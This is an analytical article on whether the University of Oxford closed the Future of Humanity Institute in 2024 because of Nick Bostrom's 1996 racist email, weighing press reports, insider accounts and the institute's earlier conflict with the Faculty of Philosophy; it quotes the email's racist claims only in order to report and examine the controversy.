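# Did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute because of Nick Bostrom's email?

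## The institute, the email and the closure

On 16 April 2024 the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre known for its work on human extinction and the dangers of artificial intelligence. Fifteen months earlier, the public had learned of a racist email that the institute's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wrote in 1996.

The institute's conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it and administered its staff and money, began years before the email surfaced. No public document shows that the email was the deciding factor in the closure, though it may have contributed.

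### What FHI was

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study what its staff called big-picture questions about humanity. The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had just given Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom received a small part of it, enough to pay a few people for three years. The journalist Tom Ough recounts this in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a 2024 history that draws on interviews with Bostrom and former staff.

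In its first years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director. One of them, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, stayed to the end and wrote the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). According to the report, 60% of the institute's funding up to 2016 came from the Oxford school that Martin's gift had created, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. After that the main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. It gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant came from what was then the largest donation in the Faculty's history, and FHI never managed to spend a large part of it.

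Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. Most of its researchers came from fields other than philosophy, including computer science, mathematics and economics, and by Ough's account the institute had grown larger than the Faculty that housed it. The researchers worked on temporary contracts, usually for two or three years. Sandberg defends the practice, saying that it is almost impossible to fire people at Oxford, so short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual candidates. He says perhaps 30% of those it hired were offered an extension.

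FHI raised its own money, but it could not spend a grant until the money reached a Faculty account, and it had to follow the university's procedures to hire staff. Employees were on fixed-term contracts, so the university could wind the institute up by letting those contracts run out, without dismissing anyone.

FHI's best-known contribution was turning existential risk, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, into an academic subject. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the case for worrying about advanced AI to a wide public, and FHI's programme on AI governance grew into an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The institute also helped shape longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its first large project, from 2006 to 2008, is less well remembered. It dealt with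 the ethics of human enhancement, including whether people should use technology to make themselves or their children cleverer, healthier or longer-lived. Bostrom had published on that subject for years, and this work influenced how people read the email.

### The email

In 1996 Bostrom was a 23-year-old student in London. He sometimes posted to the Extropians mailing list, an unmoderated forum about science fiction, future technology and transhumanism (the project of radically improving human biology and lifespan). He wrote the email for a thread about offensive content and offensive styles of communication.

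The student newspaper Cherwell printed most of the email in *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*. Bostrom began by saying that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking, and that a logically correct statement appealed to him more if it was repugnant. He gave the example "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and added, "I like that sentence and think it is true." He explained that, from what he had read, he thought Black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, and that he thought IQ matched what people ordinarily mean by smart and stupid. He said he might be wrong about the facts, and he denied disliking Black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly.

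In the thread, his point was about tactics. He wrote that most people would hear the sentence as a declaration of hatred, which he spelled out with a racial slur. He called it "laudable" to get people used to "the offensiveness of truth", but warned his fellow Extropians that talking this way to outsiders would persuade few of them and might do the speaker "some personal damage".

Bostrom presented the slur as something he imagined other people hearing, but he said he believed the claim about intelligence himself. Much of the later argument about the apology is over whether he took back both the slur and the claim.

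### The apology

Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023, in an apology posted on his website. He explained that somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material and that he wanted to release the email first. Ough identifies the searcher as Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had become one of the movement's harshest critics. Bostrom does not use Twitter, so Sandberg posted a link there for him. Ough dates the tweet to the same day as the apology, but *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time, dates it to 11 January. The later date fits better with the press reports, which began around then.

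In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the fullest published history of the institute, Ough (2025) mistakenly writes that Torres found the email "seventeen years later". The email dates from 1996 and came out in January 2023, about 27 years later (Bostrom counted 26).

In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom wrote that he "completely" repudiated the "disgusting" message, that it did not represent his views "then or now", and that using the slur was repulsive. He said he had apologised on the list within 24 hours of sending it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare leads to unequal social outcomes, including sometimes "disparities in skills and cognitive capacity", and called this a moral travesty. He listed charities he had donated to in order to fight it.

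He then raised the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability. He did not answer it, writing "It is not my area of expertise", and left the debate to people with more relevant knowledge. He also asked himself whether he supported eugenics. He said no, "not as the term is commonly understood", but favoured wide parental choice about genetic screening and some forms of enhancement, citing his own papers. As Cherwell pointed out, the 1996 email does not seem to mention eugenics.

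Bostrom never said plainly that the claim about Black people was false, and he left the question open in the one passage where he might have said so. He did reject the whole message "utterly", which, read generously, presumably includes its main claim. But he didn't explain how a sentence he had called true in 1996 could have misrepresented his views at the time.

Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, by Matthew Gault and Jordan Pearson, was among the first reports, published on 12 January. It treated the passage on genes as a return to an old and discredited debate about race and IQ, and the passage on eugenics as a tangent. It also connected both to Bostrom's earlier academic work, which listed "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity's future, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children and so lower the intelligence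 of the species. Bostrom had added that the trend might not last and that genetic engineering might offset it. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* noted that he had not explicitly apologised for what he had said about relative IQ. Two weeks later, The Editorial Board (2023), a commentary site, made the same complaint more sharply, calling both the slur and the claim repulsive.

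Some of the criticism came from Bostrom's own community. Several FHI researchers had helped to found effective altruism, and people argued about the apology on the movement's online forum. *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, the post that shared it there, called it terribly written and said it read like damage control by someone who might still hold the views to some degree. A former member of FHI told Ough that the apology was "insensitive".

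Deborah Ogunnoiki, a third-year Oxford classics student who also studied philosophy, told Cherwell that it terrified her to think that someone who could have taught her would casually suggest her race made her less intelligent. She thought the department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. A university spokesperson condemned the views in Bostrom's email "in the strongest terms possible" and said the university and the Faculty were investigating.

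The Faculty published its own statement on 13 January. It affirmed academic freedom of speech and said it does not moderate its members' opinions, but added that its board rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language" of the email. It attributed those views to the "recent apology" as well as the email so, read literally, the board was also objecting to something Bostrom had written that week. This early, public disapproval is part of why people suspect a connection, because the Faculty was already restricting FHI and would decide the future of FHI's staff later that year.

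### The closure

FHI lasted another fifteen months. On 16 April 2024 a single page and a short statement replaced its website.

The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement is mostly a record of achievements, but one paragraph describes how the institute came to close. According to that paragraph, FHI had faced "increasing administrative headwinds within the Faculty of Philosophy". The Faculty froze fundraising and hiring starting in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The paragraph ends with the date of the closure and does not mention the email, the apology or the investigation.

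Sandberg's report gives the same account in nearly the same sentences, so the two texts should count as one source from inside the institute. Bostrom was blunter in his comment to the Guardian, which the Oxford Times reprinted. He said that a "pressure to conform" had set in and that "there was a death by bureaucracy".

Oxford said much less about the closure and issued two short statements. It sent the first to the philosophy blog Daily Nous and, in almost the same words, to the student paper Cherwell. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* quotes Oxford as saying it had "taken the difficult decision" to close FHI. Oxford thanked the research team for an important contribution to the study of humanity's future but gave no reason for the closure.

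The second statement, which the university gave to the Guardian, offers at least a partial reason. In it, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that it decided to close FHI "after such consideration". The statement does not explain what was wrong with the structure, or why the review led to closure instead of a transfer or a merger. When Ough later sent the university detailed questions, it replied with this same statement.

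The statements do not agree on who acted. FHI's statement attributes the freeze and the decision on contracts to the Faculty, but does not identify who decided to close the institute. Oxford's first statement attributes the decision to the university as a whole, and its second names no one. Neither side mentions the email, but this is weak evidence that it played no part. People who were proud of FHI had an obvious motive to leave the email out of FHI's statement even if it had mattered. The university had accepted the apology as sincere in August 2023 and had little to gain from raising the subject again.

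The order of events is firmer ground. Most of the dates below come from Ough and Sandberg.

- **2005:** Bostrom founds FHI with three years of funding from James Martin's gift.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2017:** FHI launches its AI governance programme.
- **2018:** Open Philanthropy makes its £13.3 million grant, and the Faculty gets a new chair.
- **2020:** The Faculty imposes the freeze on hiring and fundraising.
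- **2021:** The AI governance team leaves the university and becomes an independent organisation.
- **August 2021:** Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigns.
- **June 2022:** Tanya Singh, a senior operations manager, leaves; the headcount is back at its 2017 level.
- **9 January 2023:** Bostrom posts the 1996 email with his apology.
- **12 January 2023:** Vice reports the story.
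- **13 January 2023:** The Faculty publishes its statement rejecting the views and the language.
- **10 August 2023:** Oxford's investigation, during which the university had suspended Bostrom, ends in his favour.
- **Late 2023:** The Faculty decides not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.
- **March 2024:** A university IT worker tells the FHI researcher Lewis Hammond that the institute is closing.
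- **12 April 2024:** FHI publishes Sandberg's final report.
- **16 April 2024:** Oxford closes FHI.

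## What the claim asserts and who has made it

The email came out more than two years after the Faculty imposed the freeze, and less than a year before the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's staff. People who say the email closed the institute can mean different things, and these dates are much stronger evidence against some versions of the claim than others.

### Three versions

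- **Sole cause:** Oxford closed FHI because of the email and for no other important reason.
- **Last straw:** Relations were already bad, and the email triggered the decision to close.
- **Contributing factor:** The email made closure likelier or quicker without being decisive.

The sole-cause version, in which the email was the only important reason for the closure, implies that FHI was in reasonable standing with the Faculty until January 2023 and would probably have survived if nobody had searched the Extropians archive. An internal paper that gave the email as the only ground for closure would support this version. Evidence that the Faculty was already restricting the institute counts heavily against it, and the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute dates the freeze to 2020. FHI might have carried on under the freeze for years, but anyone who argues this concedes that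 its relationship with the Faculty was already in serious trouble, and is now defending the last-straw version.

The last-straw version is true only if the Faculty had not settled on winding FHI up before the email came out, and the email was what finally made it decide to. The key decision is the one about contracts in late 2023, because FHI could not survive losing all its staff, whatever anyone decided later. Minutes of the Faculty's 2023 meetings could support this version, as could a board member's on-the-record account of the discussion. A plan from 2022 to let the contracts run out would refute it, as would good evidence that the Faculty would have made the same decision at the same time without any scandal. The order of events fits this version, but it fits equally well if the Faculty was slowly closing FHI anyway.

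The contributing-factor version is much weaker, and would be true if the scandal lost FHI even one useful ally. In the institute's later years, senior staff looked for ways to save it. Ough reports that they discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges and negotiated with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. If a physicist involved in those talks said that the email had put colleagues off, that would confirm this version, whatever the philosophers thought. (Ough gives no dates for the talks, so they may have failed before January 2023.) This version is almost impossible to refute, because someone would have to show that the email made no difference to anyone whose help or consent FHI needed. It could easily be true, but it explains little about why FHI closed unless someone can also say how much the email mattered.

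Much of the press coverage mentions the email and the closure in the same article without making any of these claims, and readers infer the connection. The statement that the email came out in 2023 and FHI closed in 2024 would be true even if the email had no influence on Oxford, unlike the claim that the email triggered the closure.

### Reports that mention both

The first reports relied on FHI's own account. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, published the day after the closure, reproduced the closing statement's passage about the freeze and the contracts. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* cited Sandberg's final report and attributed the closure to bureaucratic hurdles. Neither article is independent evidence against the claim that the email caused the closure, because both repeated what people inside the institute had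 written.

The Guardian discussed the email in a report on the closure by Nick Robins-Early, published on 19 April 2024 under the headline "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher". Robins-Early had comments on the closure from both Bostrom and the university. His passage on the email opens with "Meanwhile", which marks a change of subject, and covers the apology, the investigation and the condemnation of Bostrom by other effective altruism groups. He did not write that any of this led Oxford to close FHI.

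Ough (2025) disliked the article for a different reason. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, his book's chapter on FHI, he complains that the Guardian played up a single donation from Musk and used the closure to retell effective altruism's scandals. He does not accuse the newspaper of blaming the email.

Other outlets then used different parts of the Guardian's article. The Oxford Times took Bostrom's comment about "death by bureaucracy", added the university's statement and left out the email. Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, a repost by a futurist nonprofit, appears to keep the email but omit both sides' explanations, going straight from the headline about the closure to the paragraph that begins "Meanwhile". A reader of that version would reasonably conclude that Oxford had shut the institute over a racist email, although every sentence came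 from the Guardian article, which makes no such claim.

Cherwell, the student paper, is more careful about the order. It starts with the administrative explanation, including an admission from FHI's final report that the institute had not invested enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with its faculty. It then turns to the email as one of "several instances of controversy" in FHI's history. But the headline describes FHI as an institute "accused of 'eugenics on steroids'", which could lead readers to see the accusation as the reason for the closure. The phrase is Torres's, and the Observer also used it in a headline. Cherwell quotes Torres's condemnation of FHI's work, but nothing from them about why Oxford closed the institute.

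Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, an article for the technology site Futurism, reduces the story to a single sentence. It mentions the "minor controversy" over the email and then the closure "the following year", which Bostrom "lamented" as death by bureaucracy. The chronology is correct, but the sentence omits the freeze. This leaves the email as the only event before the closure and makes the bureaucratic explanation sound like Bostrom's excuse. Al-Sibai was introducing an interview about AI and presumably wasn't trying to settle why FHI closed.

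No established outlet appears to have said in its own voice that the email was the sole reason Oxford closed FHI, not even those with little sympathy for Bostrom, which would have had no reason to avoid saying so. The unqualified claim that Oxford closed FHI because of the email probably comes more from readers inferring a causal link between adjacent sentences than from anything a journalist reported.

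### Torres's statement

The strongest causal statement in print comes from Torres, the critic who found the email. Andrew Anthony quoted them in the Observer, then the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, on 28 April 2024. Torres said it was their understanding that the email "was the last straw for the Oxford philosophy department".

This is thin evidence. People say "my understanding is" about things they have heard or worked out, and Torres did not name a source. Torres was not a member of the Faculty and had no part in its decisions. Anthony's readers could not tell whether Torres had a contact there or had reasoned from the public facts that the Faculty condemned the email within days and FHI closed fifteen months later.

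Torres also had a stake in the answer. According to Ough, Torres and other critics treated the email and the apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics lay behind longtermism. If the email led Oxford to close FHI, then Torres's search of the archive had helped to close one of longtermism's main academic institutions. The statement could still be true, and someone who follows a movement this closely may well hear things that others do not, but Torres's stake means that it needs a source, and none seems to have emerged since.

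Even taken at face value, Torres's remark that the email was the last straw does not support the sole-cause version, because Torres was assuming that the Faculty already had other grievances against FHI. It is also unclear whether Torres meant that the email made the Faculty decide to close the institute, or only that the philosophers lost whatever patience they had left. The second could be true even if they had made up their minds long before.

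Members of the Faculty could clear this up but have not done so publicly. Chris Timpson, who became its chair in 2018, declined to comment when Ough approached him.

Anthony himself wrote only of a stain on the institute's reputation, which hardly anyone would dispute, and did not adopt Torres's claim. A former member of FHI similarly told Ough that the email and the argument over the apology had "further damaged" the institute's name. This damage was a cause of the closure only if the people deciding FHI's future gave weight to it, and neither Anthony nor Ough's source claimed to know that they did.

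### The rival scandal

Some commentators who looked for a scandal behind the closure pointed instead to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in late 2022. Its owner, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a billionaire and the best-known donor to effective altruism. He lost his business empire in the collapse, and a court later convicted him of fraud. The collapse came only a few months before the email became public and embarrassed many of the same people.

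Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* attacks Bostrom's email but does not directly blame it for the closure. The blog belongs to the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that had been criticising Bostrom's support for genetic enhancement since at least 2006. The commentary welcomes the closure and suggests that Bostrom still believed what he had written in the email. The writer speculates that Bankman-Fried's disgrace may have changed Oxford's attitude, and discusses the email separately several paragraphs later. At the end, the writer suggests that Oxford wants to distance itself from its twenty-year link with "this kind of thinking". That phrase presumably includes the email, so the suggestion comes close to the contributing-factor version of the claim. But the complaint covers everything FHI had stood for since 2005, and the writer offers no evidence about Oxford's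 motives beyond the closure itself.

*Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, from the bioethics news site BioEdge, goes further than juxtaposing the email and the closure. Under the question "What went wrong?", it first suggests that the collapse of FTX "may have had something to do with it". It then adds, after "Furthermore", the email and the scandal that followed, and immediately afterwards mentions the decision not to renew the contracts. The article never says that the email caused the decision, but by listing the email in answer to "What went wrong?", it implies the contributing-factor version of the claim.

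BioEdge's list omits the freeze and any earlier conflict with the Faculty, so FHI's problems seem to begin with FTX in 2022. Because the freeze came before both scandals, neither can explain how the trouble started, though either could have made it worse. The list also shows how hard it would be to isolate the email's effect. If Oxford did care about its reputation in 2023, it had two recent embarrassments to worry about, and nothing in the coverage separates the influence of one from that of the other.

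People closer to the institute asked about the email straight away. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant asked how likely it was, given the timing, that the closure was "a partial consequence of Bostrom's personal controversies". Someone replied that the controversies could hardly have helped FHI to win allies in Oxford, but that its relationship with the Faculty and the university was "already highly dysfunctional". The person who replied had been consulted for a review of FHI's position within Oxford before the controversies began, so the reply is useful evidence about relations before 2023. On the effect of the email it is only a guess, though a sensible one, and it supports at most the claim that the email contributed to the closure.

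### The denial in Ough's book

Ough's book seems to be the only one so far that directly addresses the link. Bostrom told him that he had asked the university whether the email had anything to do with the decision to close FHI, and that the university said it had not. Bostrom said he was told instead that Oxford lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Neither of the university's public statements gives this reason. Ough adds that Oxford has not contradicted this account. He had already published the exchange in nearly the same words in his 2024 essay, so the book and the essay count as one source.

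Like Torres's remark, Bostrom's denial is second-hand and comes from someone with an interest in the answer, since he would obviously prefer that his email had not led to the closure of his colleagues' institute. His account is still the easier of the two to check, because he says whom he asked and what they told him, and Oxford could correct him if he were wrong. Oxford has not corrected him, which is some evidence for his account but not much, and it has not confirmed the account either.

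Ough does not blame the email for the closure. He writes that FHI was already dying when the email came out, and that the scandal made the death "a painful one". He also describes a gathering at an Oxford pub, which staff call FHI's wake, where Toby Ord, one of its longest-serving researchers, gave the eulogy. Ord called the institute's death "over-determined". Strictly, an event is over-determined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. If Ord meant that, FHI would have closed even if the email had never come out. The email would then not be the sole cause, and as a last straw it would explain little except the timing. Ord may have meant only that a lot had gone wrong. Ough does not record which causes Ord had in mind, or whether the email was one of them.

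## The conflict between the institute and the Faculty of Philosophy

The oldest cause of the conflict was probably that FHI did not fit inside a philosophy faculty. A faculty has a fairly stable list of subjects to teach. Bostrom told Ough, roughly, that when a lecturer in ancient philosophy retires after 40 years, the Faculty hires another one. He wanted to hire quickly in whatever field looked important at the time. He also wanted to work with companies and charities, and to host conferences, without taking each plan through the university's procedures. His description of the Faculty is a caricature, and nobody there has published a reply, but others at FHI noticed the same difference.

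Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A shortage of money had hidden this difference in the early years. Sandberg writes that to pay the bills, FHI's researchers had to produce papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics. After *Superintelligence* came out, donors gave FHI larger sums with fewer conditions, and it had less reason to behave like an ordinary research group. But it still depended on the Faculty's administrators and was giving them far more work.

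### Slow money

FHI's staff invented a joke unit for paperwork called "the Oxford", the work of reading and writing 308 emails. Carrick Flynn, an administrator with a Yale law degree, had needed that many emails to get one small grant into FHI's account at the Faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. Flynn confirmed the count in April 2024, in an Effective Altruism Forum thread about Sandberg's report. This is a single case, presumably remembered because it was so bad, so it doesn't show how much work a grant took on average.

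A more serious case came during the first wave of COVID-19. FHI researchers had set up a forecasting project that, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials from several governments. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to expand it to cover the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

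Kulveit's explanation to Ough was that universities process grants much more slowly than a pandemic moves. He did not accuse anyone of blocking the project. If he is right, the university could seriously harm FHI just by working at its usual speed, so delays alone are poor evidence that the philosophers were trying to harm it.

Hiring was also slow. One former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI had once lost a recruit because of the Faculty's pace. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. The university also wanted conventional academic credentials, which he says in practice kept FHI from hiring some candidates from under-represented groups.

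FHI coped by letting its administrators work extremely long hours. Tanya Singh, the operations manager who left in 2022, sometimes worked 22 hours in a day. Flynn wrote in the Sandberg thread that this was not an exaggeration and that nobody should do it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator in the early 2010s who later ran a similar centre at Cambridge, agreed. He criticised FHI for praising people who worked like this instead of fixing "a clearly dysfunctional situation", which he thought it could have done during his time there.

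### The university's complaints

Ó hÉigeartaigh is the most useful witness against FHI, because he dealt with the Faculty on FHI's behalf for four years and has little obvious reason to flatter Oxford. In the same thread, he wrote that the breakdown was "not one-sided" and that he had partly rescued FHI's relations with the Faculty, at least for a while, so they were already in trouble several years before the freeze. In another comment, which Ough quotes, he wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

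The individual offences were small. The university criticised FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Ough also heard about a SIM card that FHI had bought for a visitor and forgotten to cancel, which left the Faculty paying the monthly charges. None of this would justify closing a research institute. But a faculty administrator would have seen the unpaid bills and missing forms and not the research. Some former staff also told Ough that FHI's managers thought they were above such things.

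Bostrom spent little time dealing with the Faculty. He protected his thinking time so carefully that Singh, at times his executive assistant, knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. He was distant from his own researchers too. One who joined in October 2021 and whose office was about twenty feet from Bostrom's recalled one group call and one or two email threads with him in about fifteen months.

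When somebody asked in the Sandberg thread whether "garden variety incompetence" at Oxford explained the conflict, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Bostrom's incompetence in managing the relationship was a big part of it, and that he would expect it to be the largest single contributor to how things ended. He later said that he would normally have phrased this more gently, but he stood by it. He also thought that Oxford had behaved very badly at times, and compared the two sides to a failing marriage in which each sees everything the other does in the worst light. He had left long before the end, so his view of it is a prediction from what he saw first-hand in the early 2010s.

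Flynn, who worked at FHI for three and a half years, put more of the blame on Oxford and wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar who became a critic, sided more with Ó hÉigeartaigh. She told Ough that stubbornness is a good quality in a philosopher but perhaps not in the head of an institute in such a political position.

Sandberg's final report agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh more than one might expect from an official history. It describes the last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but a later section, "Where we failed", admits that FHI neglected university politics. It also says that FHI made "serious missteps" in messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them, and that it somewhat failed to replace its informal early structure as it grew. Sandberg warns at the start that the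 report is neither unbiased nor complete. Because he was loyal to the institute and had reason to blame Oxford, his admissions about FHI deserve more weight than his complaints about the Faculty.

### The freeze

Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018. Bostrom would not discuss individuals, but he said he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when the institute faced new rules and procedures that seemed to him designed "to throw sand into the gears".

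A ban on new hiring and fundraising followed, starting in 2020 according to Sandberg and in late 2020 according to Ough. The researcher who joined in October 2021 thought it had begun in 2021, but also recalled getting the job offer in late 2020 and said that FHI's Research Scholars Programme, its two-year scheme for young researchers, could not recruit when it tried in January 2021. Those details fit Ough's date well enough.

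It is less clear who imposed the freeze. Sandberg names the Faculty, while Ough writes that the university did. This may just be loose wording, because the Faculty is part of the university and FHI had to hire through the university's system. If the central administration imposed the freeze, though, FHI had lost the confidence of people outside the Faculty too. Neither the Faculty nor the university has published the decision or the reasons for it.

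Even a university-wide hiring freeze in 2020 would not explain why FHI was still under restrictions two years later when the Global Priorities Institute, a younger research centre in the same Faculty, was not. Nor would it explain the ban on raising money, which the philosopher Richard Chappell, writing in the Sandberg thread, called "extremely unusual". In a forum discussion after the email came out, one participant argued that all of Oxford had stopped hiring when COVID-19 hit and that FHI's freeze was nothing unusual. The researcher who had joined in 2021 replied that FHI's freeze was separate, and that the Global Priorities Institute had continued recruiting long after FHI had to stop.

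Most of these accounts date from after the email, when people had begun to argue about Bostrom's leadership, or from after the closure. The published descriptions of the freeze all appear to come from 2023 or later. But two earlier documents exist, neither public.

The first dates from 2019. A long-serving member of FHI told Ough about an online document in which staff listed threats to the institute's survival and voted on them. Many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. The phrase "administrative headwinds" also appears in FHI's closing statement, so the member may have been using later language to summarise the old entries. If the recollection is right, staff saw the danger about a year in advance, which seems inconsistent with Ough's report that the freeze came as a shock.

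The second is the resignation letter that Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the Research Scholars Programme, wrote in August 2021 and showed to Ough. The researcher who joined that autumn quoted a senior colleague's resignation letter, also from August and almost certainly this one, as blaming an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty" for FHI's inability to hire or raise funds. This is the best evidence that the freeze came before the scandal and had nothing to do with it. Cotton-Barratt wrote the letter seventeen months before the email became public, and he was criticising Bostrom, so he had no need to invent an excuse for him.

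### What the freeze did

Staff left as usual when their short contracts ended, and FHI could not replace them. The two sides occasionally negotiated exceptions, but too few to make up the losses. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

Part of the decline came in 2021, when the AI governance team, by then FHI's largest, left. Sandberg blames the Faculty for this too, saying that the team left to escape the Faculty's administrative restrictions.

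FHI had money to hire researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, a page about a smaller grant for doctoral students, says the funder's 2018 support was for work on AI risk, pandemics and "macrostrategy", FHI's term for research into how present actions affect the long-run future. Most of the cost of such work is researchers' pay, so FHI could not spend the money as intended without hiring people. Sandberg gives two reasons why so much of the £13.3 million stayed unspent: the Faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and then it imposed the freeze.

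He does not say how much was left. An anonymous commenter in the Sandberg thread put it at £10 million or more in 2020, which is plausible but seems to be a guess from the size of the grants. The same commenter argued more convincingly that an institute with that much money could survive a ban on fundraising. The ban on hiring did the damage. In April 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another large grant for the Research Scholars Programme, according to the researcher who joined that year, but the programme still could not take on new scholars.

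Sandberg's remark about administrators also hints at an administrative reason for the freeze. A small faculty office was handling appointments, contracts and grants for an institute larger than the Faculty itself, and every new grant added to that work. The Faculty might have refused further money simply because its office could not process what FHI already had. In that case, the freeze could still have been unwise or unfair, but it need not have been malicious.

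### Punishment or pressure

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the university meant the freeze and its other measures to stifle FHI's work. *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, an unsigned forum post from 2023, claims instead that Bostrom went through five to ten administrators in a decade because he micromanaged them, and that he discouraged efforts to get on with the university. The Faculty then stopped FHI from hiring until the institute had sorted out its administrative problems.

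According to that account, the freeze was meant to pressure FHI, which could have ended it. The occasional negotiated exceptions fit this better than a plan to force the institute to close, though they don't rule out such a plan. The post is a weak source on the Faculty's intentions, since its writer wanted Bostrom gone and did not explain how they knew the terms. But its description of his management agrees with Cotton-Barratt's letter.

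Other people suspected prejudice. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that later shared a building with FHI, told Ough that the university had "a weird beef" with effective altruism that seemed to come from personal grudges. One former member of FHI wondered whether jealousy was involved. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute.

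Comparing FHI with the Global Priorities Institute helps test these theories. The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same Faculty, worked in the same building, had some of the same funders and was just as closely tied to effective altruism, yet the Faculty let it hire. It outlived FHI, though it has since closed too. A general dislike of effective altruism therefore cannot explain much. The remaining explanations are FHI's management and the character of its research, but the comparison cannot separate them, because the Global Priorities Institute was also, in Ough's words, "less zany" and "more academically legible".

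The Faculty could say which it was but has not, so even the case against FHI comes almost entirely from people who worked there. They may have left out, or never known about, complaints more serious than those about SIM cards and Gmail.

Ough's history needs care for the same reason. He first visited FHI in the mid-2010s as a self-described "breathless young newspaper reporter", and he plainly liked the place. Bostrom's own website hosts his chapter on FHI, with Ough's permission, which suggests that Bostrom does not mind people reading it. But the chapter includes Cotton-Barratt's criticisms and calls FHI a "bureaucratic sinner", so it is hardly a commissioned defence. A bigger limitation is that Ough draws on Sandberg's report and the forum thread about it, as well as his own interviews. When he and Sandberg agree, they are often relying on the same group of colleagues. Ough is most reliable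 where he saw a document himself, as with the letter, and least reliable on the Faculty's motives, which his interviewees could only guess at.

### Going over the Faculty's head

FHI tried to escape the restrictions by asking Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to make the case for more autonomy to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university. Staff told Ough that this was not well received. He gives no date, but places it before Cotton-Barratt's resignation. Oxford might understandably have resented it, because FHI was using a donor to bypass the people it needed to persuade, and that probably confirmed what they already thought of the institute.

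Cotton-Barratt's letter accidentally made the conflict worse. He had addressed it to Bostrom and shared it with staff and some allies of the institute. In it he praised Bostrom as a thinker but said that Bostrom delegated badly, had little interest in communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Somebody other than Cotton-Barratt then let the letter reach the Faculty, which learned that one of FHI's senior researchers shared its complaints. Bostrom called the letter well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year". If he was right, FHI was still making some progress with the Faculty in the summer of 2021, and the conflict was not yet hopeless.

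The Faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022, according to the researcher who had joined the previous autumn. Another forum participant suggested that it was probably reviewing every department. The researcher was confident that the review concerned FHI alone, partly because of an email the Faculty had sent to staff, but never heard the result. The forum participant who called relations "already highly dysfunctional" was consulted for what may have been the same review. It considered "various options" for FHI, but nobody has said what they were. If closure was one of them, people in Oxford were discussing it before anyone outside the Extropians list had heard of Bostrom's email.

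FHI had meanwhile moved to Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford that it shared with effective altruist charities. Ough doubts that this helped its standing with the university. After Singh left, the Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Sandberg notes that FHI also lost the ability to update its website that year.

That summer many of the people at Trajan House were travelling to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning to give away a fortune. His money would not have solved FHI's main problem even if he had been honest, because FHI already had millions that it was not allowed to spend on staff. By the end of 2022 a handful of researchers remained, with a great deal of freedom and little organisation. Ord and Sandberg still ran a weekly seminar, which drew between four and fifteen people.

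## Whether the email affected the decision to close

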